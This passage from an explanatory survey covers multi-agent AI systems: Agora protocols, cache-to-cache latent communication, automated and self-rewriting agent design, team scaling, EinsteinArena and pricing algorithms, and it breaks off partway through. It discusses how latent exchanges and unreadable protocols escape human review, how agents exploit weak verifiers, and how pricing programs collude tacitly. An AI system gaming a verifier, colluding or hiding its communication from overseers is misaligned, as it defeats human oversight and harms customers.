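Agora's protocol documents are easier to review than much of what agents exchange. They are in plain text, and somebody who has never programmed could follow most of the weather document. The hash also fixes the wording, so the silent edits that Kraishan found in the MCP registry can't happen under the same identifier. (Agora uses an old hash function, SHA-1. Since 2017 researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an operator worried about attackers would want a newer function.)

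But no step in Agora requires a person to read a protocol document, and Marro and colleagues present the lack of human intervention as an advantage. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that agents store and retrieve these documents without a central authority, so an operator may not know which ones are in use. The 85 assistants and 15 servers in the demonstration form 1,275 possible assistant-server pairs. If each pair negotiated one document and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take more than five working weeks. Ten times as many assistants and servers would form a hundred times as many pairs. Sharing reduces the number of documents, but the agents decide how much to share.

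Reading the document also doesn't show how the agents will behave, because the hash doesn't cover the routines each agent writes for itself. A routine could return Fahrenheit even if the document specifies Celsius. The messages may be hard to interpret too. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, an exchange under an established Agora protocol may need no message parameters. A log might then contain little more than a hash, which is meaningless without the document.

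A document from a stranger carries the same risk as an MCP tool description, and a model may also turn it into code. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the text, but the original may be harmful. The databases in the demonstration would have spread a harmful document as readily as a useful one.

Routines are predictable, which makes oversight easier. An operator can test a routine before using it and have software check every message against the protocol document, both of which are much harder with free conversation. The natural time for a person to step in is when the agents agree on a document, because they do this far less often than they send messages.

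The obstacle is cost. If ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs 10 dollars, K in the earlier illustration rises from 30 cents to 10.30 dollars, and the break-even point rises from 10 exchanges to about 343. An operator could spread the expense by approving each hash once for all its agents, but it would probably still skip the review for weather forecasts. For a protocol that issues refunds, a 10-dollar review is cheap compared with a single 4,800-dollar mistake.

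## Cache-to-Cache: models that exchange internal states instead of text

Agents using Agora write their own message formats, but they still exchange text that a person can read. With Cache-to-Cache (C2C), one language model instead sends another the numbers it computed while reading a question, and the second model uses them to write its answer. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is faster and more accurate than exchanging written messages. Later experiments cast doubt on how much information the second model gets from the first.

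### Why text is a slow link

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a model reads, it computes vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent each token in its context, and these vectors are its internal state. To communicate with another model through text, it has to turn this state into tokens one at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the whole model. The other model then reads the text and computes its own internal state.

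When models communicate in text, writing takes most of the time. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, two models took an average of 1,596 milliseconds to answer a question together, and the sender spent 1,312 of those writing an 80-token message. The receiver read its 332-token input in 32 milliseconds, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

Text also leaves out some of what a model's internal state represents. Fu and colleagues imagine a coding model that tells a writing model where to insert a paragraph in a web page. The coding model's internal state represents a piece of code as a paragraph separator, but its message is vague, so the writing model puts the text in the wrong place.

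### The key-value cache

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. The layer computes a key and a value for every token. The key works roughly like a label for the information in the value. The layer also computes a query for the current token, compares it with all the earlier keys, and mixes the corresponding values, giving the most weight to the best matches. In "The bank refused the card because it had expired", the query for "it" might match the key for "card".

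The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of computing them again. The cache holds an internal representation of all the text the model has processed so far.

Fu and colleagues first tested whether a better cache alone could improve a model's answers. The model got 58.4% right when it read only the question and 63.4% when it also read some worked examples. The researchers then let the model read the examples but deleted the examples' part of the cache before it answered. It still got 62.3% right, so most of the benefit came from how the examples changed the model's representation of the question.

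### How C2C merges two caches

Under C2C, both models read the same question. Fu and colleagues call the one that provides its cache the Sharer and the one that answers the Receiver. The two caches usually differ in size, and the same number can mean different things in each. C2C therefore pairs up the models' tokens and layers, starting from the last layer, and a small neural network called a fuser combines each pair of layers. In simplified form, the Receiver's new cache at layer n is

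C′ₙ = Cₙ + gₙ × wₙ × P(Cₙ, Sₙ)

Here Cₙ is the Receiver's own cache and Sₙ is the Sharer's cache at the paired layer. The projector P combines the two into a correction to the Receiver's cache. The weight wₙ depends on the question and scales the correction. After training, the gate gₙ is either 1, which applies the correction at that layer, or 0, which leaves the layer's cache unchanged. For example, if a number in the Receiver's cache is 0.40, the projector's output is 0.50 and the weight is 0.2, the new number is 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.50 when the gate is 1 and stays at 0.40 when the gate is 0.

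Fu and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general questions and instructions with answers. They trained it to make the Receiver more likely to produce the right answer, not to translate the Sharer's state accurately, a distinction that matters for anyone who later wants to interpret the exchange.

The correction has to be added to the Receiver's cache. When the researchers replaced that cache with a translation of the Sharer's, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, worse than guessing. Adding the correction raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) attributes such failures to the receiving model, which can't work from a replacement cache, even one that closely resembles its own. The gates were less selective than the design suggests. After general training, more than 98% stayed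 open, and regulation came mostly from the weights. After training on questions for a single test, about 53% were open.

### Accuracy and speed

The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the Receiver. The tests covered general knowledge and science, and one covered a range of subjects in Chinese. On its own, the Receiver averaged 37.0%.

| Sharer | Sharer alone | Text exchange | C2C | C2C's speed relative to text |
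|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times |
| Llama3.2-1B | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times |

The last Sharer scored so badly alone because it often didn't follow the instructions. The 14-fold speed-up is due to its long messages. The average speed-up of 2.5× in the paper's abstract is close to the mean of the other two rows.

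These results are less impressive than they look, partly because the text exchange made poor use of messages. The prompt limited the Sharer to one sentence of background knowledge and didn't allow it to give the answer. C2C also makes little sense when one model is much better than the other. With the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B as the Sharer, C2C averaged 51.4%, but that model alone scored 76.6% and was slightly faster. A more complex fuser reached 68.7%, still below the larger model alone.

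Much of the gain didn't require a second model. When Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as both Sharer and Receiver, it averaged 46.4%, only 1.5 points less than with a different Sharer. Ordinary further training of the Receiver gave 41.5%, so the fuser helped, but most of its benefit came from training it to reuse the model's own cache.

Each pair of models also needs its own fuser in each direction, so ten models would need 90. A full training run took 45 to 54 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised processor), although about 300 of the 1,929 training steps were enough for similar accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried a shared intermediate format, similar to a common standard for tools, that would require only two translators per model, one into the format and one out of it. They tested it on only a few models.

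### LatentMAS: a team without training

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the training by giving every agent the same model, or at least one with layers of the same shape. In its system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn, and only the solver writes text. A model normally turns its last layer's vector into a token and uses that token as its next input. A LatentMAS agent instead uses the vector itself, after a fixed adjustment, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. It then passes its whole KV cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own cache.

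The appeal is that a vector can hold much more than a token. Zou and colleagues assume that a vector of d numbers encodes d independent features, each with three possible values. It then has 3^d possible states, and a token is one choice from a vocabulary of size V, so the text needed to replace one step is at least

d × log 3 / log V tokens.

For Qwen3-4B, with d = 2,560 and a vocabulary of about 152,000, this is about 236 tokens. The calculation shows how much a vector could hold if the assumption were true, but not whether the next agent uses any of it.

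Across nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model. It was also 2.8% more accurate than the same team exchanging text, and four times as fast. On school-level maths problems, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 81.1% alone, 92.3% in a text team and 93.8% with LatentMAS. Some of the differences are tiny. On a 30-problem competition paper, the same model solved one more problem with LatentMAS than with text, which raised its score from 53.3% to 56.7%.

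Many researchers have since proposed variants, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) counts 18 main methods, nine of which send KV caches. Probably the strongest follow-up is *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which handles cases where the receiver hasn't seen the source text. Its trained translator beat both text and C2C in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. C2C was a weak baseline here because its designers meant it for models that read the same input. All the models tested came from the Qwen3 family. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no training and takes a weighted average of two models' caches, which must have the same shape.

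### Whether the receiver uses the message

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the agents communicated. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving LatentMAS's receiving agent the cache from a different question. If the sender's thoughts about the current question mattered, accuracy should have fallen. In the Qwen3 models, the average difference stayed within 2.8 points, the same size as the gain over text that Zou and colleagues claimed. On medical exam questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a different question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver benefited from having some normal cache in front of its own, almost regardless of what that cache contained.

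The channel does work when the receiver needs it. In another test, only the sender saw a list of four invented pairings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to match a word to its name. Qwen3-8B got all 500 questions right in each of three runs, but only about a quarter when the sender's list was irrelevant. When it received the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers followed that question's list, so the channel also transmits wrong information.

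C2C did worse, and its released fuser showed no detectable transfer of specific information in this kind of test. This fits the finding that a model gains nearly as much from sharing with itself as with another model. The test is more demanding than C2C's training, in which both models could read the questions.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar check on LatentMAS's method and got mixed results. On harder maths problems, Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from the exchange, 6.7 of which depended on the message being about the right problem. On easier ones, the right message helped the 4B model but seemed to hurt the 8B model. Their samples were smaller than Cheng and colleagues', but the message's content may well matter more when the receiver can't easily solve the problem alone.

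### What a reviewer can see

When agents exchange internal states instead of text, a person who supervises them by reading their messages has nothing to read. This is a different problem from having too many messages to read. If LatentMAS gives a wrong answer, the ordinary log doesn't show whether the planner, the critic or the refiner made the mistake.

In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the Receiver correctly answered an accounting question on its own, choosing $2,500. After merging its cache with that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had answered incorrectly, it chose $3,700. It made the same mistake when the models exchanged text, but that exchange left a message people could examine. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could protect privacy because it exposes less explicit text. Having less text to examine also makes oversight harder.

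Text is an imperfect basis for oversight too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind its answer. But a reviewer can at least check a written claim, for example by comparing a fare with the airline's price list.

The first of three replies to the concern is that operators can record the exchange, since the cache is already in their computers' memory. The files would be large. In Qwen3-0.6B, each token adds 57,344 numbers to the cache, so a 170-token question takes up about 20 megabytes at two bytes per number, while a written message takes a few hundred bytes. An operator could instead store the sender's model and input and recompute the cache when needed. Either way, people would have a record of the exchange but still couldn't understand it.

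Another reply is that people can partly decode the exchange. Zou and colleagues built a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context, while the next agent still receives only the cache. In one question, a doll cost as much as three action figures, and a toy car cost 4 dollars. In its text, the refiner wrongly included the car's price in the doll's, and the solver made the same mistake.

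They then checked 100 cases by hand. The intermediate text contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong and in 3 of the 80 where it was right. This is encouraging, because a reviewer who flagged every faulty text would have caught most of the wrong answers with few false alarms. But the text shows what an agent would have written and doesn't translate the vectors it sent. A difficult question could cause errors in both the text and the cache, even if the text revealed nothing about the cache. Writing the text also takes up much of the time saved by sending the cache.

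Studies disagree on how well people can interpret the vectors that a single model uses for its own reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) matches these vectors to written reasoning steps and describes them as faithful, compressed versions of those steps. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) finds that such readings are not specific enough to explain what the vectors do. *HyLaT* (2026) shows that the vectors in messages between agents cluster by subject. A reviewer might therefore be able to tell that two agents were discussing medicine, but not which drug they recommended.

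The most practical reply is that operators can switch the channel off. Closing all of C2C's gates leaves the Receiver's own cache unchanged, and a LatentMAS team can go back to writing text. Accuracy might fall only slightly or not at all. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which exchanging internal states matched text but never beat it. The main drawback would be lost speed, which is also why an operator would be reluctant to switch the channel off.

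For now, this exchange is possible only when both models' internal states are accessible, which in practice means open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) or models that belong to the same company. A developer who pays for a model over the internet normally gets only text back, and A2A deliberately hides the internal workings of one company's agent from another's. A company can connect its own models without these barriers, and outsiders would see only the final answer.

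There is no public evidence of a deployed product that uses the method. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, from October 2026, states that agents in deployed systems exchange information only as text. The paper makes this claim in its introduction without surveying companies, so private use remains possible. Some software reuses caches between copies of the same model, but only to avoid processing the same text twice, and the text remains readable.

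## Automatically designed agent teams and what teams achieve

People chose the roles in LatentMAS's team of planner, critic, refiner and solver. A language model can also design a team by writing a program that connects several agents, testing it, and then writing a better one. Teams of agents have improved on mathematical records and found hundreds of software flaws in a single search, but on some tasks a team does worse than one agent and costs more.

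### A model that writes agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) treated agent design as a search problem. Earlier methods mostly varied the wording of an agent's prompts and kept its other parts fixed. Hu and colleagues had a model write the whole agent as a program, which can contain any combination of prompts, tools and steps. In their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, one model (the meta agent) writes agents that run on another. In these experiments, GPT-4 was the meta agent, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

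One cycle works as follows:

1. The meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores. At the start, the archive contains agents that people designed, such as one that reasons step by step before answering.
2. The meta agent describes a new idea in words, writes it as code, and reviews it twice to make sure it is new. The researchers provide basic functions, such as one for calling a model, so the meta agent only has to write the function that turns a question into an answer.
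3. The system runs the new agent on a set of questions with known answers. If the code fails, the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the next cycle begins.

One run used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. In the third cycle, the meta agent wrote a program that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. A simplified version, with an invented number of drafts, might look like this:

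```python
def forward(question):
    drafts  = [ask("Solve this step by step.", question) for i in range(5)]
    revised = [ask("Find and fix any mistakes.", question, d) for d in drafts]
    return most_common(revised)
```

Each call to `ask` gives a model its own instructions, so the program is a small team that makes ten calls where a plain agent makes one. Later designs in the run reused this pattern. The best one also had an elaborate feedback mechanism that combined ideas from cycles 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when they first appeared. This is why the archive keeps all the agents, not just the current best.

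Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 or 30 cycles, then tested the best agents on questions that the search hadn't used. The table compares these agents with the best of seven hand-designed agents and with an automatic method that changes only the prompts.

| Test | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt search | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
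| Maths | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| General knowledge | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The gains in reading and maths are large. The three-point gain in science is within the margin of error, and Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had too little scientific knowledge for a better design to help. The search rewarded only accuracy, so it didn't penalize designs that make many model calls.

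The maths agents also did well on tasks that weren't used in the search. One scored 69.5% on another set of school maths questions, where the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%. Of the top three agents that the search developed for GPT-3.5 on ARC, one scored 48.3% when it ran on the stronger Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent, but another scored only 38.7%.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) gives a more sceptical account of the same method. It reports that, in a run on hard science questions, scores rose and fell from cycle to cycle without a clear upward trend. Designs based on repeated sampling (asking the same question several times and combining the answers) averaged 82.19%, only 1.34 points above the average for all designs, and more specialised forms of teamwork added almost nothing. The paper concludes that the search often rediscovers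 repeated sampling under a more complicated name. Meta Agent Search names the agents it designs, and one is called "Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement Agent". Accuracy was already above 80%, so a clever design also had less room to improve it than with GPT-3.5.

A narrower search can at least find designs that are cheaper to run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that AFlow, which assembles agents from ready-made building blocks, found designs that let small models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55% of its running cost.

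### Successors that rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent never changes. *ADIAS* (2026) describes later systems in which the part that makes the improvements can also be edited. A related system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent keeps its earlier versions in a branching archive, so several lines of descent can develop in parallel. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version relies on test results, which are much easier to get than proofs but less reliable.

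*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence that the agent uses for each rewrite. Earlier systems generally used one failed attempt. The Mendel version can also examine its attempts at several tasks together, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the results on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source software. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0%, and a similar system called SICA improved from 17% to 53%. On a set of 60 tasks, a later system solved 34 (56.7%) and the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 47 (78.3%). The Mendel Gödel Machine also scored 93.3% on Polyglot, a programming test. These systems used different underlying models, and the first two used different subsets of tasks, so the figures don't show which method of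 rewriting is best. A final score alone also doesn't show how much of the result came from the rewriting and how much from the model.

People still supply the tasks, the score and the budget. Hu and colleagues also supplied the first agents, ran all generated code in isolated containers, and inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour. They point out that code is easier to inspect than many other ways of representing an agent. One person could read thirty short programs in a day or two, but this advantage is smaller for a coding agent that has rewritten itself many times.

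The score matters most, because the search keeps whatever raises it. For example, if a search scored customer-support agents only on how quickly they issued refunds, it would discard an agent that stopped to ask whether 4,800 meant dollars or cents. A second test that the agent can't see offers some protection against designs that suit only the first. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that one recent system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after such a hidden evaluation.

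### When a team beats one agent

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so it may do better only because it gets more attempts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate this effect from the effect of working as a team. They compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, task prompts and total limit on reasoning steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent.

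The study covered four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step combines their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the members discuss the problem as equals. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its members talk to each other. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the four kinds of team.

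| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and structures, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

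The financial questions suited a team because they divide naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can work out the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time and often runs out of steps before it has looked at everything.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the previous one. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe research to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful, and the rest of the effort went into messages.

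Kim and colleagues also found that a team tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, because a good agent leaves little room for improvement while the coordination overhead stays the same. But the threshold is rough, because they calculated it from two estimated effects, and one of them, the effect of team size alone, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It also has exceptions. Centralised teams did badly on the command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well below 45%, and decentralised teams helped with the office tasks, where it was well above.

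Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on combinations it wasn't fitted to, but it picked the best team structure for 87% of them, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. So it is more useful for choosing a team structure than for predicting how well the chosen team will do.

The study's most dramatic numbers concern errors. Taking a single agent as 1, Kim and colleagues put "error amplification" at 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent agents. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes, but these figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The increase in failed tasks is much smaller. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of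 their failure rates is

(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18.

That is 18% more failures. The amplification factor also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures, such as efficiency. The order of the structures is still plausible, because an orchestrator that reviews results can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while a step that only joins answers passes the mistake on.

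Coordination also increases token use. Compared with a single agent, independent agents used 58% more tokens, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined team size in web development. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while the total kept increasing. The best size will differ for other kinds of work, and a team that uses few tokens per agent doesn't necessarily build a better website.

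All nine models in Kim and colleagues' study are now at least a generation old. If the 45% pattern holds, teams should be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve, because a single agent will exceed the threshold more often. But people will give those better models harder and longer tasks, where a single agent again fails most of the time.

### EinsteinArena and the kissing number

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, as six coins fit exactly around a seventh of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12, though Isaac Newton and David Gregory argued in 1694 over whether a thirteenth sphere would fit. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

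In other dimensions, mathematicians have only lower and upper bounds on the kissing number. A valid arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions proves that the kissing number there is at least 593, though a better arrangement may exist. The lower bound in eleven dimensions stood at 582 for about forty years, until the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, then raised it to 593.

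In March 2026, researchers at the AI company Together AI and Stanford University opened EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on unsolved problems. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion forum and a verifier, which is a program that scores submissions. Agents can download one another's best solutions and improve them (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*).

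For the kissing number, an agent submits a list of directions in which to place the spheres. If the spheres have radius 1, the centres of any two must be at least 2 apart. The verifier adds up the shortfalls over all the pairs:

score = sum of max(0, 2 − distance).

A valid arrangement scores 0. In the two-dimensional case, seven coins around a central one would leave neighbouring centres about 1.736 apart. Each of the seven neighbouring pairs is 0.264 short of the required distance of 2, so the score is about 1.85. An agent can use this score to judge how close an invalid arrangement is to working, whereas a plain "invalid" would give it nothing to improve.

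The first target was 594 spheres. Several agents had been making small improvements to an arrangement with a score of 0.156. On 8 April an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others began refining it. One of them, KawaiiCorgi, replaced the score with a smoother function that standard software could minimise, and this reduced the remaining overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰.

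The verifier couldn't detect an overlap this small because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. The organisers had to improve the verifier overnight, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), and eventually had it calculate to 80 digits. But even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ makes an arrangement invalid. KawaiiCorgi found that most of the numbers describing the angles between the spheres were almost whole numbers, such as 1.9999..., and rounded them. This gave an exact arrangement of 594 spheres that the verifier could confirm with whole-number arithmetic.

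Bianchi and colleagues then "had agents build on their result". The rounding method worked up to 600 spheres without much difficulty. All the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared a core of 496, which led an agent to search a wider family of exact coordinates, where it found an arrangement of 604. By 11 April, three days after alpha_omega_agents submitted its result, the record had risen from 593 to 604.

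The paper attributes the whole improvement to open interaction between agents. Its account fully supports this only for the step to 594, because the other ten spheres came from agents that the researchers had assigned to the problem. People were also involved in ways that are hard to measure, since EinsteinArena doesn't require agents' owners to identify themselves or explain what help they gave. On another of its problems, a student gave an agent suggestions and left it to write the code. Bianchi and colleagues don't report a test in which the same agents worked alone with the same amount of computing, so the benefit of sharing remains uncertain. The submission history is still good evidence that agents used one another's work, because successive solutions have the same underlying structure.

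The result is much more certain than the explanation for it. A computer can quickly check all 182,106 pairs among the 604 spheres, so nobody has to trust the agents or read their discussions. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that another multi-agent system has since reported exact arrangements of 604 spheres. The paper's own system, Qiushi Engine, improved the lower bounds in nineteen other dimensions, by from one sphere in dimension 25 to 8,736 in dimension 43. The paper provides proofs and data that others can check.

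By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had set records on 11 of its 15 problems, some of them by less than a millionth. All the problems have an objective score, and Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not transfer to fields without one. They often had to strengthen their verifiers, because agents optimise so hard for the score that they run into any flaw in it. (Agents can also exploit a weak verifier deliberately, as in Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 agents, which a later section covers.)

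Google (2026) makes broader claims for its agent teams, which can work for hours or days. It reports that they solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, one of them with a computer-checked proof of more than 40 pages, and built a working simulator of a computer processor from scratch. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the announcement doesn't compare the teams with a single agent.

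### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a comparison to test whether agents find more security flaws in software when they can coordinate. The researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new.

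The alternative was Anthropic's usual method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code and has no contact with the others. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones 21. The coordinating agents also used about four times as many tokens, so the cost per flaw is a fairer comparison:

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
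|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Flaws in the core directories | about 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core directories | at most about 203,000 | about 310,000 |

The two groups searched different code, so the threefold efficiency advantage for coordination in the first three rows may not be due to coordination alone. The researchers had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere and found roughly half their flaws outside those directories. Code outside the core may well get less attention from developers and so contain more flaws that are easy to find.

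Counting only the core directories reduces the advantage to about 1.5 times. The true figure could be higher, because this calculation includes all the coordinating agents' tokens, even those used outside the core. It could also be lower, because "roughly half" is approximate and 21 flaws is a small sample. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic's description of the two methods as comparable in the core directories is reasonable.

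So the freedom to choose where to search accounts for much of the difference, and the forum may account for little of it. The experiment changed both at once, and Anthropic doesn't report testing a group of agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate, which would separate the two effects. Coordination may still have helped the agents choose well. Anthropic says the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such teamwork to overtake uncoordinated search in future. A coordinating group running on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws, so the quality of the model also made a large difference.

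The two methods had just 12 flaws in common, which means that the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate counts. If the coordinating agents found 12 out of 21 flaws in one sample, they probably found about the same proportion of all the flaws in the core directories, which gives a total of

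133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233.

Together, the two groups found about 142 of these, so around 90 would remain if every flaw were equally easy to find. Both groups probably found the easy ones first, so the real number is likely to be higher. An operator who wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has a good reason to use both methods.

The count of 266 also depends on the arbiter, which is an AI agent. A program can prove that 604 spheres don't overlap, but deciding whether a piece of code is a security flaw takes judgement, and an arbiter can accept a false flaw or reject a real one. People could check its decisions, which would take one person almost seven weeks at an hour per flaw.

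Checking how the agents worked would take far longer. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 27 million tokens is about 20 million words, which would take a fast reader about eight months of full-time work. The forum is shorter and easier to follow, but it leaves out anything the agents didn't post.

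## Pricing algorithms: collusion without an agreement

Unlike the agents that searched for security flaws, which coordinated through a forum, pricing programs can coordinate by observing one another's prices. In simulations, and apparently at German petrol stations, such programs have kept prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, so it is hard to apply to this behaviour.

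### When undercutting pays

In the Bertrand pricing game, sellers set their prices at the same time and customers then choose. If the products are identical, a seller who charges one cent less gets all the customers, so competition pushes the price down to cost. Most of the studies below use a version in which the products differ slightly, so the more expensive seller keeps some customers.

Suppose sellers A and B each pay $1 to make a unit. If they charge p_A and p_B, A sells

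100 × x_A / (x_A + x_B + 1) units, where x = e^(4 × (2 − p)) for each seller.

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. Three pairs of prices matter here, with profits rounded to ten cents:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.80 | $33.80 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.00 | $20.20 |

The competitive price is $1.47, where neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Their joint profit is highest at $1.92, so a single owner of both firms would choose that price. But if B charges $1.92, A can earn an extra $7.20 by dropping to $1.66. B has the same incentive, so in a single-period game both end up at $1.47.

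Repetition changes this. If B responds to the cut by charging $1.47 in the next period, A can do no better than match it. A then earns 41.00 + 22.30 = $63.30 over the two periods, compared with $67.60 for keeping the price at $1.92. If B would never return to the high price, and a dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, A does better not to undercut as long as

δ ≥ (41.00 − 33.80) / (41.00 − 22.30) ≈ 0.39.

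For firms that change prices every day, δ is very close to 1. The sellers don't have to discuss any of this; each only has to expect the other to punish a price cut. Economists call the result tacit collusion.

### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from charging price a in situation s. After each period, the program updates one entry:

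new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit the program has just earned, and s′ is its new situation. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any price a′ in that situation, and δ discounts it because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how much the new information changes the old estimate.

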